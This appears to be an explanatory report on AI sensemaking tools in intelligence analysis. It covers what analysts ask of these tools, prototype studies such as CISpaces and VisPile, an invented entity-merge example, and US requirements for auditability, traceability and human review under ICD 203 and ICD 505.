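# AI tools for intelligence analysis: requirements for auditability and human approval

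## What are AI sensemaking tools, and how do intelligence agencies use them?

An AI sensemaking tool is software that helps an analyst find, link, summarise and interpret information to reach a judgment. Intelligence agencies use these tools on intercepted messages, reports from human sources, satellite imagery, commercial records and the press. Some tools only pick names out of a text, while others answer questions in full sentences or draft part of an assessment. In the United States, the users are the 18 agencies and offices of the intelligence community (IC), including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which recruits human sources abroad; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications; and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the armed forces.

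The customers of intelligence can seldom check it for themselves. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers rely on a service to gather and interpret information they cannot reach themselves. An analyst who relies on a tool delegates part of that work again, to software that the customer never sees. Analysts, lawmakers and oversight bodies (institutions such as parliamentary committees and inspectors general that check the legality or conduct of intelligence work) therefore want to know where a tool's statements come from and who is responsible for them. Some of their demands are binding requirements under Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 505, the main US directive on AI in intelligence, which requires auditability, traceability and human responsibility. Others are analysts'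 wishes or design practices that no rule requires.

### From raw report to finished intelligence

Agencies have long described their work as a cycle of collection, processing, analysis, production and dissemination. Collection yields raw reports, such as an intercepted call, a source's account of a meeting or an invoice. The cycle ends with finished intelligence, an assessment that an agency has reviewed and issued to policymakers, commanders or other customers. According to *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, Sherman Kent popularised this scheme just after the Second World War, when information was scarce. The cycle is a fair guide to which office does what, but it explains little about how an analyst gets from many reports to one judgment.

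Researchers on AI tools usually take their definition of sensemaking from work at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993) defined it as searching for a representation and encoding data in it to answer a particular question. A representation can be a timeline, a table, a map or a chart of who owns which company. Suppose an analyst sorts shipping papers by date, then finds that her question depends on who owns the ships. She replaces the timeline with an ownership chart and files the same papers in it. Some papers will not fit the new chart, and this "residue" gives her a reason to revise it. Each change of representation takes effort, but it can make every later step easier, and Russell and colleagues thought that people underestimated this benefit.

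Two of the four researchers, Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, applied the idea to intelligence analysts in a 2005 paper. They broke the analysts' work into mental steps and used "think aloud" sessions, in which people say what they are thinking as they work. Rojo's course slides, which share the paper's title, *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology*, summarize the result as two loops.

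In the foraging loop, the analyst gathers evidence. She searches the available sources, puts whatever might matter into a "shoebox", and copies the passages relevant to her question into an evidence file. In the sensemaking loop, she arranges that evidence in a schema (an organised pattern such as a network of contacts), forms hypotheses, tests them against the evidence and presents a case. As she goes, the material becomes more structured and the work takes more effort. She also returns to the search when a new hypothesis raises a question she cannot answer from the evidence file.

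Pirolli and Card presented this model as preliminary. Rojo notes that analysts who handle human sources and those who trace money have different skills and data. A model broad enough to cover both leaves out much of their daily work. It is still useful for classifying software, because each kind of tool takes over a recognisable part of one loop.

### What a tool can do at each step

Foraging starts with material that the analyst may not be able to read, so speech recognition turns calls into text and machine translation turns the text into English. According to another opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, the NSA's programme identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages so that analysts can sort millions of intercepts and open only the relevant fraction. Document retrieval then ranks texts by how well they match a query, based on either shared words or a numerical measure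 of similar meaning.

Next, an extraction program marks each mention of an entity, which is a person, organisation, place or object that the tool represents as one item. It can also mark events, such as who sold what to whom, and when. Pirolli and Card had already proposed highlighting names and numbers, and summarising documents automatically, to reduce the time analysts spend scanning. Foraging involves a trade-off between looking widely, narrowing the set of documents and reading closely, and an analyst who uses summaries to look more widely reads fewer of the documents herself.

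To arrange the evidence, a tool must perform entity resolution, which means deciding whether two records, such as a mention of "J. Novak" in one report and "Jan Novak" in another, refer to the same entity. It can then build a graph, a diagram in which entities are points and relations are lines, and the analyst can ask who is two steps away from a given company. Rojo describes the benefit as memory outside the head, since people can hold only a few hypotheses and pieces of evidence in mind at once and can see the rest on a screen. But every path and every count of contacts in the graph depends on entity resolution, because it determines how many points the graph has.

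At the hypothesis stage, a tool can propose explanations and list the evidence that would distinguish them. Pirolli and Card saw an opportunity for tools to help here, because analysts tend to interpret new data according to their expectations and neglect evidence against a hypothesis they favour. A tool works against these habits when it produces several rival explanations, but probably strengthens them when it produces a single fluent story.

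In the last stage, presentation, a tool can draft text, shorten it or compare it with the agency's writing standards. *VTDP*, a guide to designing visual displays, describes this stage as presenting insights together with the patterns in the data that support them. A drafting tool can easily include the insights but leave out the supporting patterns.

### What language models and agents add

Analysts had link-analysis software long before they had chatbots. A person, or an import rule that a person wrote, enters each entity and each link, for example that a man owns a telephone and that the telephone called another one. This work is slow, and the software is of little use on ordinary prose until someone has converted the text into fields. But every line in the chart corresponds to a stored record that an analyst can open.

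A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. It adds to link analysis because, given an instruction and a few reports, it can extract names, translate, summarise, suggest an explanation and write a paragraph without anyone having to prepare fields first. However, it lacks the stored record that supports each statement in link analysis. A sentence in its output may be based on a report it was given, on something in its training text, or only on which words were likely to come next, and an analyst cannot tell which by reading the sentence. Developers reduce this problem by retrieving documents first, placing them in the model's input and instructing it to cite them.

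An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. Agents usually run in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of available tools, then outputs a command, such as a database search. A surrounding program runs the command and returns the result to the model, which outputs the next command, until the task ends or a limit stops it. A plain chatbot waits for the analyst between steps, while an agent can search a company register, join two records, search again on the joined record and draft a note before anyone reviews its work. If its permissions allow, it can also change the databases it works on.

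Agents need connections to data, and the DIA is building some. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, quotes a DIA official on plans to link certain older datasets through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets AI models call outside data sources and tools. *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* (Collins, 2026) presents agents as becoming the community's most critical new capability. That claim comes from an enthusiastic trade outlet for government contractors, while the agencies' own statements put large teams of agents some years off.

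### What agencies have disclosed

The best-documented tool is OSIRIS, which the CIA's Open Source Enterprise built for public information. The office's director, Randy Nixon, announced it in 2023 as a chatbot for the whole intelligence community that would summarise open-source material and give citations, according to Popular Science's *The CIA is building its version of ChatGPT*. In May 2024 the CIA's technology chief told Fortune (2024) that OSIRIS was the only large-scale use of a language model that the agency had disclosed. He added that the CIA used other kinds of AI on foreign-language text and video.

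*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Ewbank, 2024) gives the fullest description of OSIRIS. Jennifer Ewbank ran the CIA's digital directorate until early 2024, so she knew the system from inside and had reason to present it well. She says OSIRIS summarises large volumes of open-source reporting, and officers use its chatbot to question assumptions or explore alternative scenarios. She also says it "does not produce analytic products".

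CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that the agency had had more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The projects included data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which cites Politico. The number of projects is a weak measure of how much the agency uses AI, since it includes both trials and tools in daily use.

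Cointelegraph's *CIA to integrate AI ‘co-workers’ to process intelligence, catch spies* reports that Ellis plans to put AI co-workers in all of the agency's analytic platforms within "the next couple of years". They would help draft key judgments (the main conclusions of an assessment), edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards and flag trends for human review. Ellis promised that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but drafting a key judgment comes close to that because it involves choosing between interpretations of the evidence. Defense One reports that he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

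Other US agencies have gone their own ways:

- The DIA runs ChatDIA, which Breaking Defense describes as the first generative AI chatbot on the top-secret network that the intelligence agencies share. In a podcast of 3 September 2026 from War Room (2026), an outlet of the US Army War College, the DIA's chief AI officer, Major General Robert Kinney, discussed using commercial AI tools to support analysts without replacing them.
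- The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery and maps, was already circulating AI-generated products in June 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, it puts a standard notice on them so that commanders and the president know that no person has touched the content.
- The NSA plans a mission centre for AI as part of a reorganisation that was due to start in October 2026 and to reach full capacity in January 2027, as Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, relays from Nextgov/FCW.

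Collins reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered intelligence agencies to speed up their purchases of AI, and that the CIA has since rebuilt its digital directorate and opened an office for dealing with companies. Review has not sped up to match. According to an essay on uneven modernisation in The Cipher Brief, an analyst may get machine-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate and for someone to validate the sources. A person might catch a mistake during these slow steps, but they are also the obvious ones to shorten.

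Even tools that handle only public material are worth attacking. Citing unnamed officials, Volz, Pager and Barnes reported in *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* that in November 2026 the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were dealing with a breach of an open-source intelligence analysis system. The officials did not publicly identify the system and said the intruders had not reached classified material.

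### An invented example: three reports on Jan Novak

In an invented case, an analyst is looking into purchases of controlled valves. Governments restrict exports of these valves because they have military as well as civilian uses. The analyst's tool finds three reports.

- Report 1 is a shipping invoice that names Jan Novak of Vienna, born 1979.
- Report 2 comes from a human source, who says that a Jan Novak in Vienna bought controlled valves.
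- Report 3 is a press article about Professor Jan Novak, born 1979.

The tool treats the three as one man and drafts a sentence: "Professor Novak buys valves for a weapons programme."

Jan Novak is a very common name in Central Europe. The invoice and the source's report share a name and a city. The invoice and the press article share a name and a birth year. The source's report and the press article share nothing but the name, and yet the draft needs precisely those two to be about the same person, because it makes the professor the buyer. The invoice has served as a bridge between them. Logically the reports allow five arrangements: one man, three different men, or two men with any one of the reports standing apart. The professor is the buyer in only two of the five. (They need not be equally likely, but the tool has given no reason to prefer one.)

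The draft also states a source's claim as fact. None of the reports mention the weapons programme, which probably got in because texts that mention controlled valves often mention weapons.

Little of this is visible to a reader, because the sentence is short, specific and grammatical. A reviewer who opens the three reports will find the name Jan Novak in each, and the graph will show a single point with three lines running to it, which looks like agreement between independent sources. The tool joined the records earlier, when it arranged the evidence in the sensemaking loop, and the text does not mention that decision. Human analysts' reasoning gets lost too. The Cipher Brief observes that the alternative hypotheses and the weighing of sources do not accompany the finished document. The error also reinforces itself, because the next search on the merged entity would bring up the professor's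 publications and conference trips, and a paper on fluid mechanics would look like confirmation.

The Novak sentence also causes no obvious failure. Edmondson argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility put pressure on judgment, and that this pressure rarely shows up as immediate error. The sentence would suit such a platform well, and other assessments may have repeated it by the time someone in Vienna points out that the professor has never bought a valve.

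Five requirements follow from the case:

1. Every statement must lead back to the passage that supports it, so that a reviewer who follows "weapons programme" arrives at no report at all.
2. The tool must make no silent merge, which means that it may not join two records into one entity without telling the analyst and keeping the means to undo the join.
3. The tool should have read-only access, permission to search and read data without changing or deleting it, so that the three original reports survive whatever it concludes about Novak.
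4. A named person must review the proposed identity and the drafted sentence, and accept responsibility for them, before either takes effect.
5. The system must keep a record from which someone other than the user can later establish what the tool and the analyst did, and test it against the rules.

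## What do analysts ask of these tools?

Analysts most want software that saves them time, according to *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2022). Before building a tool, the researchers questioned five experienced analysts from an international agency for about three hours. The analysts also cared about where information came from and how a colleague had reached a conclusion. These two wishes resemble the first and last requirements in the Novak case, which were a path from each statement to its source and a record that others can examine.

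### Who took part in the studies

For *Preliminary Perspectives on Information Passing in the Intelligence Community*, Block, Bookner and colleagues (2023) interviewed sixteen people at the 2022 Summer Conference on Applied Data Science (SCADS), an eight-week programme at North Carolina State University. The organisers wanted to build a "tailored daily report", a digest that software would compile for each analyst. The interviewees had worked as analysts for between six months and 26 years, in fields such as signals, languages and cyber threats. Each interview lasted about an hour and was not recorded, but one researcher took notes while another asked questions.

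Block and colleagues chose to ask people what starts a piece of work, where the information comes from and who receives the result, instead of asking which features they wanted. Designers could then work out the features from the answers. The researchers call their findings preliminary because they had coded the notes only once. They give no counts, so a reader cannot tell how common each complaint is.

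Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, took a looser approach. Its staff talked to intelligence experts, watched them work with old systems and new AI, and spoke to analysts outside defence. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), which came out of this work, is a "biscuit book", a short guide for casual reading. It lists questions that people put to the researchers, such as "Do we really need AI?" and how to tell whether a system is any good. It doesn't give the number of participants, and it often blends what analysts reported with what the researchers concluded.

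Two more studies come from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Anna Knack, Richard Carter and Alexander Babuta published the first in 2022, on what analysts need before they can trust machine learning. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, they consulted stakeholders and concluded that much depends on the individual analyst's expertise.

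The second study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), draws on interviews and focus groups held between June 2023 and January 2024 with staff of the UK's intelligence agencies and assessment bodies. It also includes a tabletop exercise in which senior officials responded to AI-derived intelligence, so it covers the customers of intelligence as well as the analysts. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, was one of the two bodies that commissioned the study, and its director co-signed a foreword urging wider use of AI.

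### Requests that recur

Analysts often have to work from second-hand information. The five in the focus group considered access to the primary source important for a precise assessment but difficult to get. They also stressed provenance, the record of where a statement or data item came from and how people or programs changed it. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong, 2021) assumes that analysts must be able to explain the evidence behind a claim and their reasons for a decision. A tool should therefore let them inspect both its explanation and the process that produced it. The researchers interviewed six experienced analysts to find out what such a tool would need to take into account.

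This request is partly compatible with the wish for speed, although the two seem to compete. An analyst compares a tool's answer with answers from elsewhere, as Dstl observes, and learns about both the tool and the world by doing so. If she cannot see how the tool got its answer, she trusts it less and the comparison takes longer. Dstl thinks AI could shorten some decisions from weeks or days to minutes, though people would lose some of the time saved working out why the system answered as it did. Estimates of time saved can easily leave out this loss. Hughes and colleagues cite a Deloitte estimate that an analyst who uses AI for tasks such as transcription and research could save more than 45 working days a year.

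Analysts also want to see how uncertain a statement is. Their own reports use specific wording for likelihood so that readers can tell a probable claim from an unlikely one. A language model writes both in the same confident prose. Hughes and colleagues recommend that the UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office issues common analytical standards, develop standard terms for the limits of AI-derived intelligence. They also want guidance on when readers must be told that AI contributed to an assessment.

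If the tool gives an 80 per cent probability that the three Novaks are one man, the analyst would still need to know whether four in five similar matches had proved correct in the past, or whether the model had merely produced a plausible number. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), a report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, deals with trust in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. It proposes a study because it was still unclear how analysts handle a model's uncertainty information and how far that information affects their trust and reliance.

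There is less direct evidence that analysts ask for the power to correct a tool, and much of it comes from designers. Dstl recommends that users help decide how to measure whether a system works, so that they feel involved. But six analysts who later assessed the tool that Toniolo and colleagues built all considered provenance very important, provided that nobody could edit it. On this view, an analyst may overrule the tool's conclusion about Novak but not change the record of how the tool reached it.

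Finally, a tool has to fit the work that people already do. Some analysts told Block and colleagues that their day starts from emails and formal requests, while others described "hair on fire" visits from colleagues that change the day's priorities. Analysts also said repeatedly that there is too much information to take in. Finished intelligence often "died" in a database because the people who needed it received no notice or missed it, and someone then had to telephone them. On these calls, analysts also explain sections of the report to each other. A daily digest could get some of these reports to the people who need them, but it could also replace the calls in which one analyst warns another about a weak paragraph.

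Old software adds to the difficulty. Dstl found agencies running new systems on top of old ones, and sometimes nobody was sure how they were connected. The analysts who assessed Toniolo and colleagues' tool raised concerns about security restrictions on sharing, limited bandwidth and compatibility with their existing systems. Dstl warns that untrusted systems worth millions of pounds sit unused around the world.

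### Where analysts differ

During the SCADS programme, people repeatedly told Block and colleagues that talking to one analyst tells you only about that analyst. Many interviewees insisted that they worked alone and by their own methods, but the same interviews contained many accounts of phone calls and conversations across cubicle walls. Analysts' methods may be less individual than they believe, but they do disagree about explanation and automation.

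Knack, Carter and Babuta found that technical explanations of machine learning concentrate on the mathematics. They recommended fitting the explanation to the person's expertise, as UKAuthority reports, since a linguist who reads intercepts and an engineer who tests models need different things. For the customers of intelligence, Hughes and colleagues propose a layered document, with an assessment that any minister can follow and details of the system's performance and limits available on request. The six analysts who assessed Toniolo and colleagues' tool similarly asked for provenance to appear only when they called for it. Layers let people with different needs use the same document, but a hurried reader may never open the second layer, which is the only place the error in the Novak case would be visible.

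Analysts disagree about automation, even within the group of six in the VisPile trial described below. Dstl attributes part of the disagreement to different ideas of what analysis is. Analysts who see it as a science favour structured methods, which are easier to build into software, while those who see it as a craft rely on judgment formed by experience. Some analysts compared working with certain AI systems to babysitting a narrow-minded genius. Dstl partly agrees with the craft view, arguing that experts under pressure recognise a situation as similar to an earlier one and imagine how a response would turn out, which current AI does badly.

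Customers make a different distinction. The decision-makers whom Hughes and colleagues studied had more confidence in AI that identifies events than in AI that explains their causes, and they trusted it more when other, interpretable sources agreed. They would probably trust a tool that spots a lorry in a satellite image more than one that helps draft key judgments, as the CIA plans, because such judgments usually explain why something is happening.

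### CISpaces: analysts map their own reasoning

Toniolo and colleagues built a prototype called CISpaces (Collaborative Intelligence Spaces) based on what their focus group wanted. The analyst maps her argument by dragging reports into a workspace and linking statements that support or contradict each other. For common patterns of inference, the program offers critical questions. For example, if she believes the water contains bacteria because a laboratory found them, she has to consider whether the laboratory has the expertise to test for them. The program then works out which sets of statements hold up against the objections and presents those sets as hypotheses.

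When evidence is missing, the analyst can send a structured form to a group of contributors. The program combines their answers using Bayesian analysis, which revises probabilities as evidence arrives, and adds the result to the map as another argument. The program also keeps a provenance chain for every item, which records who did what to which document, back to the first source.

The team demonstrated these parts on an invented scenario that two US analysts helped write. People in the city of Kish fall ill around the time of an explosion at a pumping station. One explanation, that supplies from the emergency services caused the illness, depends on a statement that these services may be using local water. An aid organisation's officer had taken that statement from a crisis report, which the provenance chain shows is a year old. Once the analyst enters this as an objection, the program rejects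 the statement and the explanation that depends on it. This leaves two of the three hypotheses, one of which no longer explains the illness.

The six analysts who assessed CISpaces came from the UK and the US, and none had been in the focus group. They watched a ten-minute video instead of using the tool, then answered 35 multiple-choice questions on a five-point scale and 17 open ones. Most of their ratings were favourable. They liked seeing rival hypotheses side by side and being able to follow a colleague's reasoning, and one valued that the map forces an analyst to structure the work. Another, when asked what makes an analysis robust, answered, "Audit trail of the conclusion and how it was developed."

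The six analysts' main complaint was about time. One thought that writing out the nodes and drawing the diagrams would "increase the time required tenfold", and another considered the tool better suited to training. Several thought it could be useful for long-term strategic work. All six would have welcomed a feature that automatically drafted reports from the map.

Toniolo and colleagues conclude that their methods may improve performance in analysis, and they blame the drawbacks on the interface and on poor integration with other systems. The first claim goes well beyond the evidence, since ratings of a video cannot show that anyone reached better conclusions. A statistical model of what would lead analysts to adopt CISpaces also gave odd results. For example, analysts who expected better output from it tended to find it less useful, which the team attributes to the small sample. The second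 claim is also doubtful, because the complaint about time concerns drawing the argument map, which is central to the method. A language model could now draft the map in seconds, but the map would then show the model's arguments, and the analyst would no longer have to work out her own.

### VisPile: analysts delegate the reading

VisPile reduces how much an analyst has to read. Coscia and Endert (2025) developed it over a year with US signals intelligence analysts, programme coordinators and managers, whom they met every two weeks. The system combines a language model with a knowledge graph, a network of facts in the form "John likes Sally". The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, extracts these facts from each document, and the program stores the source of each one. The program then groups facts with similar meanings, keeps one to represent each group and lists all the documents the group came from.

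The analyst sorts documents into piles on the screen and gives the model a task for each pile, such as summarising events, extracting names or answering a question. She can see the exact instructions and change parts of them, or write her own. Three buttons help her check the response:

- Extract highlights names in the response that also occur in the graph, which can expose a name that the model invented.
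- Link pairs each sentence of the response with the most similar sentence in the pile.
- Suggest searches the whole collection for the five documents closest to the response and adds any that the pile lacks.

Six professional US analysts each spent an hour freely exploring KRONOS, an unclassified set of 845 news reports about a disappearance on an invented island, with VisPile. Researchers noted what they said as they worked. All six began with large piles of documents and gradually split them up. One was glad not to have to read 200 documents and used the model to generate questions that could start an investigation. Another observed that VisPile had many "features for not reading documents" and wanted to use them. Two analysts turned to the graph when they wanted a direct answer to a specific question.

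All six analysts had concerns about trust. The model invented the meaning of an acronym for one analyst and gave another inconsistent answers. A third could not find a fact and did not know whether the documents lacked it or the model had missed it. A fourth said, "The trust is never there for me at the start", and responds by reading more. But one analyst trusted the model more than themselves to find information in a large collection, and preferred to start from its answer. Three checked facts with Link, and one used Suggest to look for an answer that the collection contained but the model had not given.

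Link always finds the most similar sentence in the pile, whether or not that sentence supports the response. It would probably pair "Professor Novak buys valves for a weapons programme" with the human source's report about Jan Novak and the valves. An analyst in a hurry could take the pairing as confirmation, although the source mentioned neither a professor nor a weapons programme. Suggest looks for documents that resemble the model's response, so it is more likely to find support for a wrong answer than a report that contradicts it.

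Coscia and Endert also treat the number of documents behind a fact as a rough measure of how well supported it is. One of the analysts who assessed CISpaces had warned that a single piece of information often reaches analysts in several versions, which they mistake for separate pieces. Ten newspapers that copy one agency report would make a fact look well supported in VisPile. Coscia and Endert acknowledge that they did not match people, places and events across documents. VisPile would therefore not check whether the three reports on Jan Novak concern one man, and a search for his name would probably list facts from all three together.

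### From stated wishes to better judgments

The studies that state a number of participants heard from at most 39 analysts in total, counting both groups that Toniolo and colleagues consulted. These analysts' employers let them talk to researchers, and some worked at or visited a laboratory that develops new analytic methods, so they may be more open to new software than their colleagues. Hearing from six professionals is still useful in a field this secretive, because even one can reveal a fault that the designers missed, as happened with the warning about repeated reports. But six people are too few to show how widespread a preference is.

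The tasks were also easier than real ones in some ways. Every document in KRONOS has fewer than 1,000 words and belongs to a fixed collection about one island. A wrong answer in the trial could not endanger a source or anger a minister. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, and a current model would probably make fewer crude errors such as the invented acronym. The remaining errors might be harder to notice, because analysts who rarely find mistakes have less reason to keep checking.

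The features analysts like may also not be the ones that make them more accurate. Participants in the VisPile trial liked not having to read the documents, but reading them is how an analyst would discover that the professor and the buyer share only a name. Coscia and Endert note research suggesting that generative AI may affect experts' critical thinking. Neither they nor Toniolo and colleagues report scores for whether anyone's conclusions were correct. Experiments on showing provenance to readers and on automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking) come closer to measuring the effect of such features.

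Dstl says direct tests are rare because researchers seldom know what would have happened if a commander had decided differently, and because the armed forces have few people free for controlled trials, so the results may not reach statistical significance. It therefore favours trying tools in real settings and letting users describe how they work, even if people judge their own performance badly. This is a sensible way to find out whether analysts will use a tool. Researchers could test whether it makes analysts more accurate by planting known errors in an exercise, such as the false link between the Novaks, and counting how many analysts catch them with and without the tool.

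## What do United States rules require?

US rules require some, but not all, of what the analysts want. Congress passes statutes, which mostly specify what policies the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) must write. The president issues memoranda that bind the executive branch. The DNI issues Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs), which contain most of what a developer would recognise as requirements for a tool. A change at one level can leave a gap at another, as happened in June 2026 when President Trump withdrew a memorandum that part of ICD 505 depends on.

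### ICD 203 and its analytic standards

ICD 203, *Analytic Standards*, governs how US agencies write their assessments, with or without AI. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill numbered S. 4615, would turn these standards into law, and its section 603 largely repeats them. Analysts must be objective, keep policy preferences out, deliver in time for customers to act and use all the relevant information available. They must also follow standards of tradecraft, the working methods of analysis. Among other things, an assessment must:

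- describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods behind its judgments;
- state how likely an event is and how confident the analyst is in the basis for that judgment;
- distinguish the underlying information from assumptions and judgments;
- assess plausible alternative hypotheses;
- tell customers whether a major judgment departs from earlier published analysis.

The sentence from the Novak case, "Professor Novak buys valves for a weapons programme", breaks four of these standards. It describes no source, gives no likelihood, presents a source's claim as fact and mentions no alternative.

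The standards also require analysts to state an assumption explicitly when it bridges a key gap in the information, and to explain what follows if it proves wrong. The belief that the professor and the buyer are one man is such an assumption. But the standards apply to the finished product. If a tool merged the records a week earlier without notifying the analyst, she cannot state the assumption because she does not know she is making it.

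### Audits and the model registry

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It applies to AI that intelligence agencies develop, acquire or use, and to AI that others use on their behalf. Avril Haines, then the director, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration.

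Paragraph D.4.c requires an agency's AI, including the associated hardware, software and data, to be auditable for performance and compliance with guidance. The agency must audit the AI periodically, and its staff must be able to review and verify the results. ODNI did not set an interval or require an outside auditor. On the wording alone, an agency could satisfy the rule with an occasional audit by its own technical staff.

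Such an audit also does not reconstruct a single judgment. Auditors could run a tool on thousands of pairs of names, find that it nearly always matches them correctly, and still not know whether it was right about Jan Novak. For that they would need a log of what happened in his case, which D.4.c does not describe.

Paragraph D.4.d of ICD 505 requires agencies to track AI provenance throughout the system's life. The intelligence community's chief AI officer, a post created by ICD 505, designates a central registry and decides what an entry contains. Each agency must document and register every model there. Staff across the community can search the registry, although agencies may keep especially secret entries in separate registries. In the Novak case, the registry should at least identify the model that drafted the sentence. It would not show which report, if any, the model relied on for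 the weapons programme, because the paragraph covers model provenance (the model's history), not the provenance of individual statements.

ODNI added several duties that help agencies notice when a tool goes wrong:

- Agencies must keep testing their AI for unexpected shifts in performance (D.5.e).
- They must give the chief AI officer at least 30 days' notice of expected changes that could seriously harm another agency's work (D.5.f).
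- They need a process for establishing who is accountable for an inaccurate output, and must tell users how to give feedback on performance (D.4.b).
- They must have procedures for reporting misuse, with anonymous complaints where appropriate (D.3.a).

An analyst who discovers the false link between the Novaks should therefore have somewhere to report it, and the agency should have a way to respond.

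### Responsibility, notice and the power to reject

Paragraph D.6.a makes intelligence personnel responsible and accountable for analysis, decisions and outcomes that draw on AI, so an agency cannot blame the software for the sentence about Professor Novak. This is a weaker requirement than prior approval. ODNI does not require a named person to review each AI proposal before it takes effect, so ratification in that strict sense is a design practice that agencies may adopt.

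D.6.b requires agencies to tell people who receive intelligence data when AI produced or "substantially influenced" it, for instance through a watermark. Agencies may leave out the notice when operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. The notice that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency puts on its AI-generated products is one way to meet this requirement.

ODNI did not define "substantially influenced," so some cases are hard to decide. Suppose the tool only matches the three Novaks and an analyst writes the whole assessment. A notice seems necessary because the match determines the conclusion, but an office could argue that none is required because a person wrote the text.

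D.6.b also requires that personnel be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace AI-derived findings "when appropriate". For a developer, this is one of the more concrete requirements in ICD 505. A tool that writes a merged identity into a shared graph and has no command to undo it would probably not comply, because the analyst could disagree with the finding but not replace it. However, the directive does not require the tool to notify the analyst of the merge, so the analyst may not know there is a finding to challenge.

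### Traceability and support for analytic standards

Paragraph D.7.b requires agencies to maintain traceability between an AI's input data and its output "to the maximum extent practicable". How much this requires depends on the tool's design. A search program can easily store the document and passage behind each result. A language model may draw a phrase from its training text without keeping a link to any source, and the agency could argue that tracing the phrase is impracticable. The agency could also choose a design that rejects phrases without a source. ODNI does not specify in D.7.b who decides which of these approaches is good enough.

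AI must also carry forward the handling restrictions on the data it analyses, as far as this is appropriate and feasible. If an AI could reveal or recreate classified data it has been exposed to, its output by default takes the highest classification of all that data. Staff may mark an individual output differently if classification guidance allows. A summary of the press article about Professor Novak could therefore be top secret by default because of other material the model had handled. Agencies need a reliable history of each model to apply this rule.

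Under D.7.c, agencies must, when relevant, design and deploy AI so that personnel can meet analytic standards, including ICD 203 and ICD 206, the directive on citing sources in finished intelligence. This extends the standards from the product to the tool. A reviewer can fairly use this requirement to argue against silent merges, because an analyst cannot state an assumption that the tool hides. But a developer cannot test software against that argument as she could against a rule such as "ask before joining two records".

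### Exceptions, waivers and missing rules

ICD 505 does not cover all the AI that intelligence officers may use. ODNI made three exceptions:

- Free public AI is exempt from almost all of the directive if the agency uses it lawfully, on the same terms as the public, and no intelligence agency has modified it. Only paragraph D.5.b, on risk management, still applies.
- The directive does not apply to testing a product before a decision to buy it, as long as the agency does not also use the product in operations.
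- Some intelligence agencies belong to a larger department. The directive does not cover AI that the department provides, if nobody uses it for intelligence purposes and it does not run on the intelligence community's networks.

Agencies may also grant themselves waivers from the minimum practices for managing risk, without prior approval from anyone outside the agency. They must report each waiver to the intelligence community's chief AI officer within three days, and that officer must make it available to ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer. The waiver power does not cover the requirements for audits, staff responsibility or traceability, but phrases such as "when appropriate" and "practicable" give agencies flexibility in meeting them.

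ICD 505 has no rule on merging entities or on read-only access. An agency could follow every paragraph and still run a tool that merges two people's records on a weak match, or an agent with permission to overwrite the reports it reads. The directive covers access to data in D.7.c, which applies the "responsibility to provide" principle from an older directive on sharing information. That principle concerns making information available to those who need it and does not limit what software may do to the information once it has access.

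### What NSPM-11 removed

For much of its risk management, ICD 505 relied on National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden issued on 24 October 2024 with a companion text known as the AI Framework. The framework banned certain uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed more scrutiny and listed minimum practices for managing risk, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is a US advocacy group that campaigns for stronger oversight of government AI.

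On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its section 3(f) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". This did not repeal ICD 505, since the DNI issued the directive under statutes and an executive order on intelligence activities, and did not cite NSM-25 as an authority. The effect varies from one duty to the next:

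| Duty in ICD 505 | Position after NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Periodic audits (D.4.c) | Stands on its own |
| Model provenance and registry (D.4.d) | Stands on its own |
| Staff responsibility, notice to recipients, power to reject findings (D.6) | Stands on its own |
| Traceability (D.7.b) and support for ICD 203 and ICD 206 (D.7.c) | Stands on its own |
| Adherence to AI ethics guidance (D.3.d) | Stands on its own, and a statute also refers to the ethics principles |
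| Impact assessments (D.3.e) | The duty remains, but two of the three texts that define it are gone; guidance from ODNI's civil liberties officer is left |
| Community risk framework (D.5.b) | The duty to have one remains, but its compulsory minimum content came from NSM-25 |
| Waivers and the inventory of restricted uses (D.5.b) | Both depend on minimum practices and use restrictions that came largely from NSM-25 |

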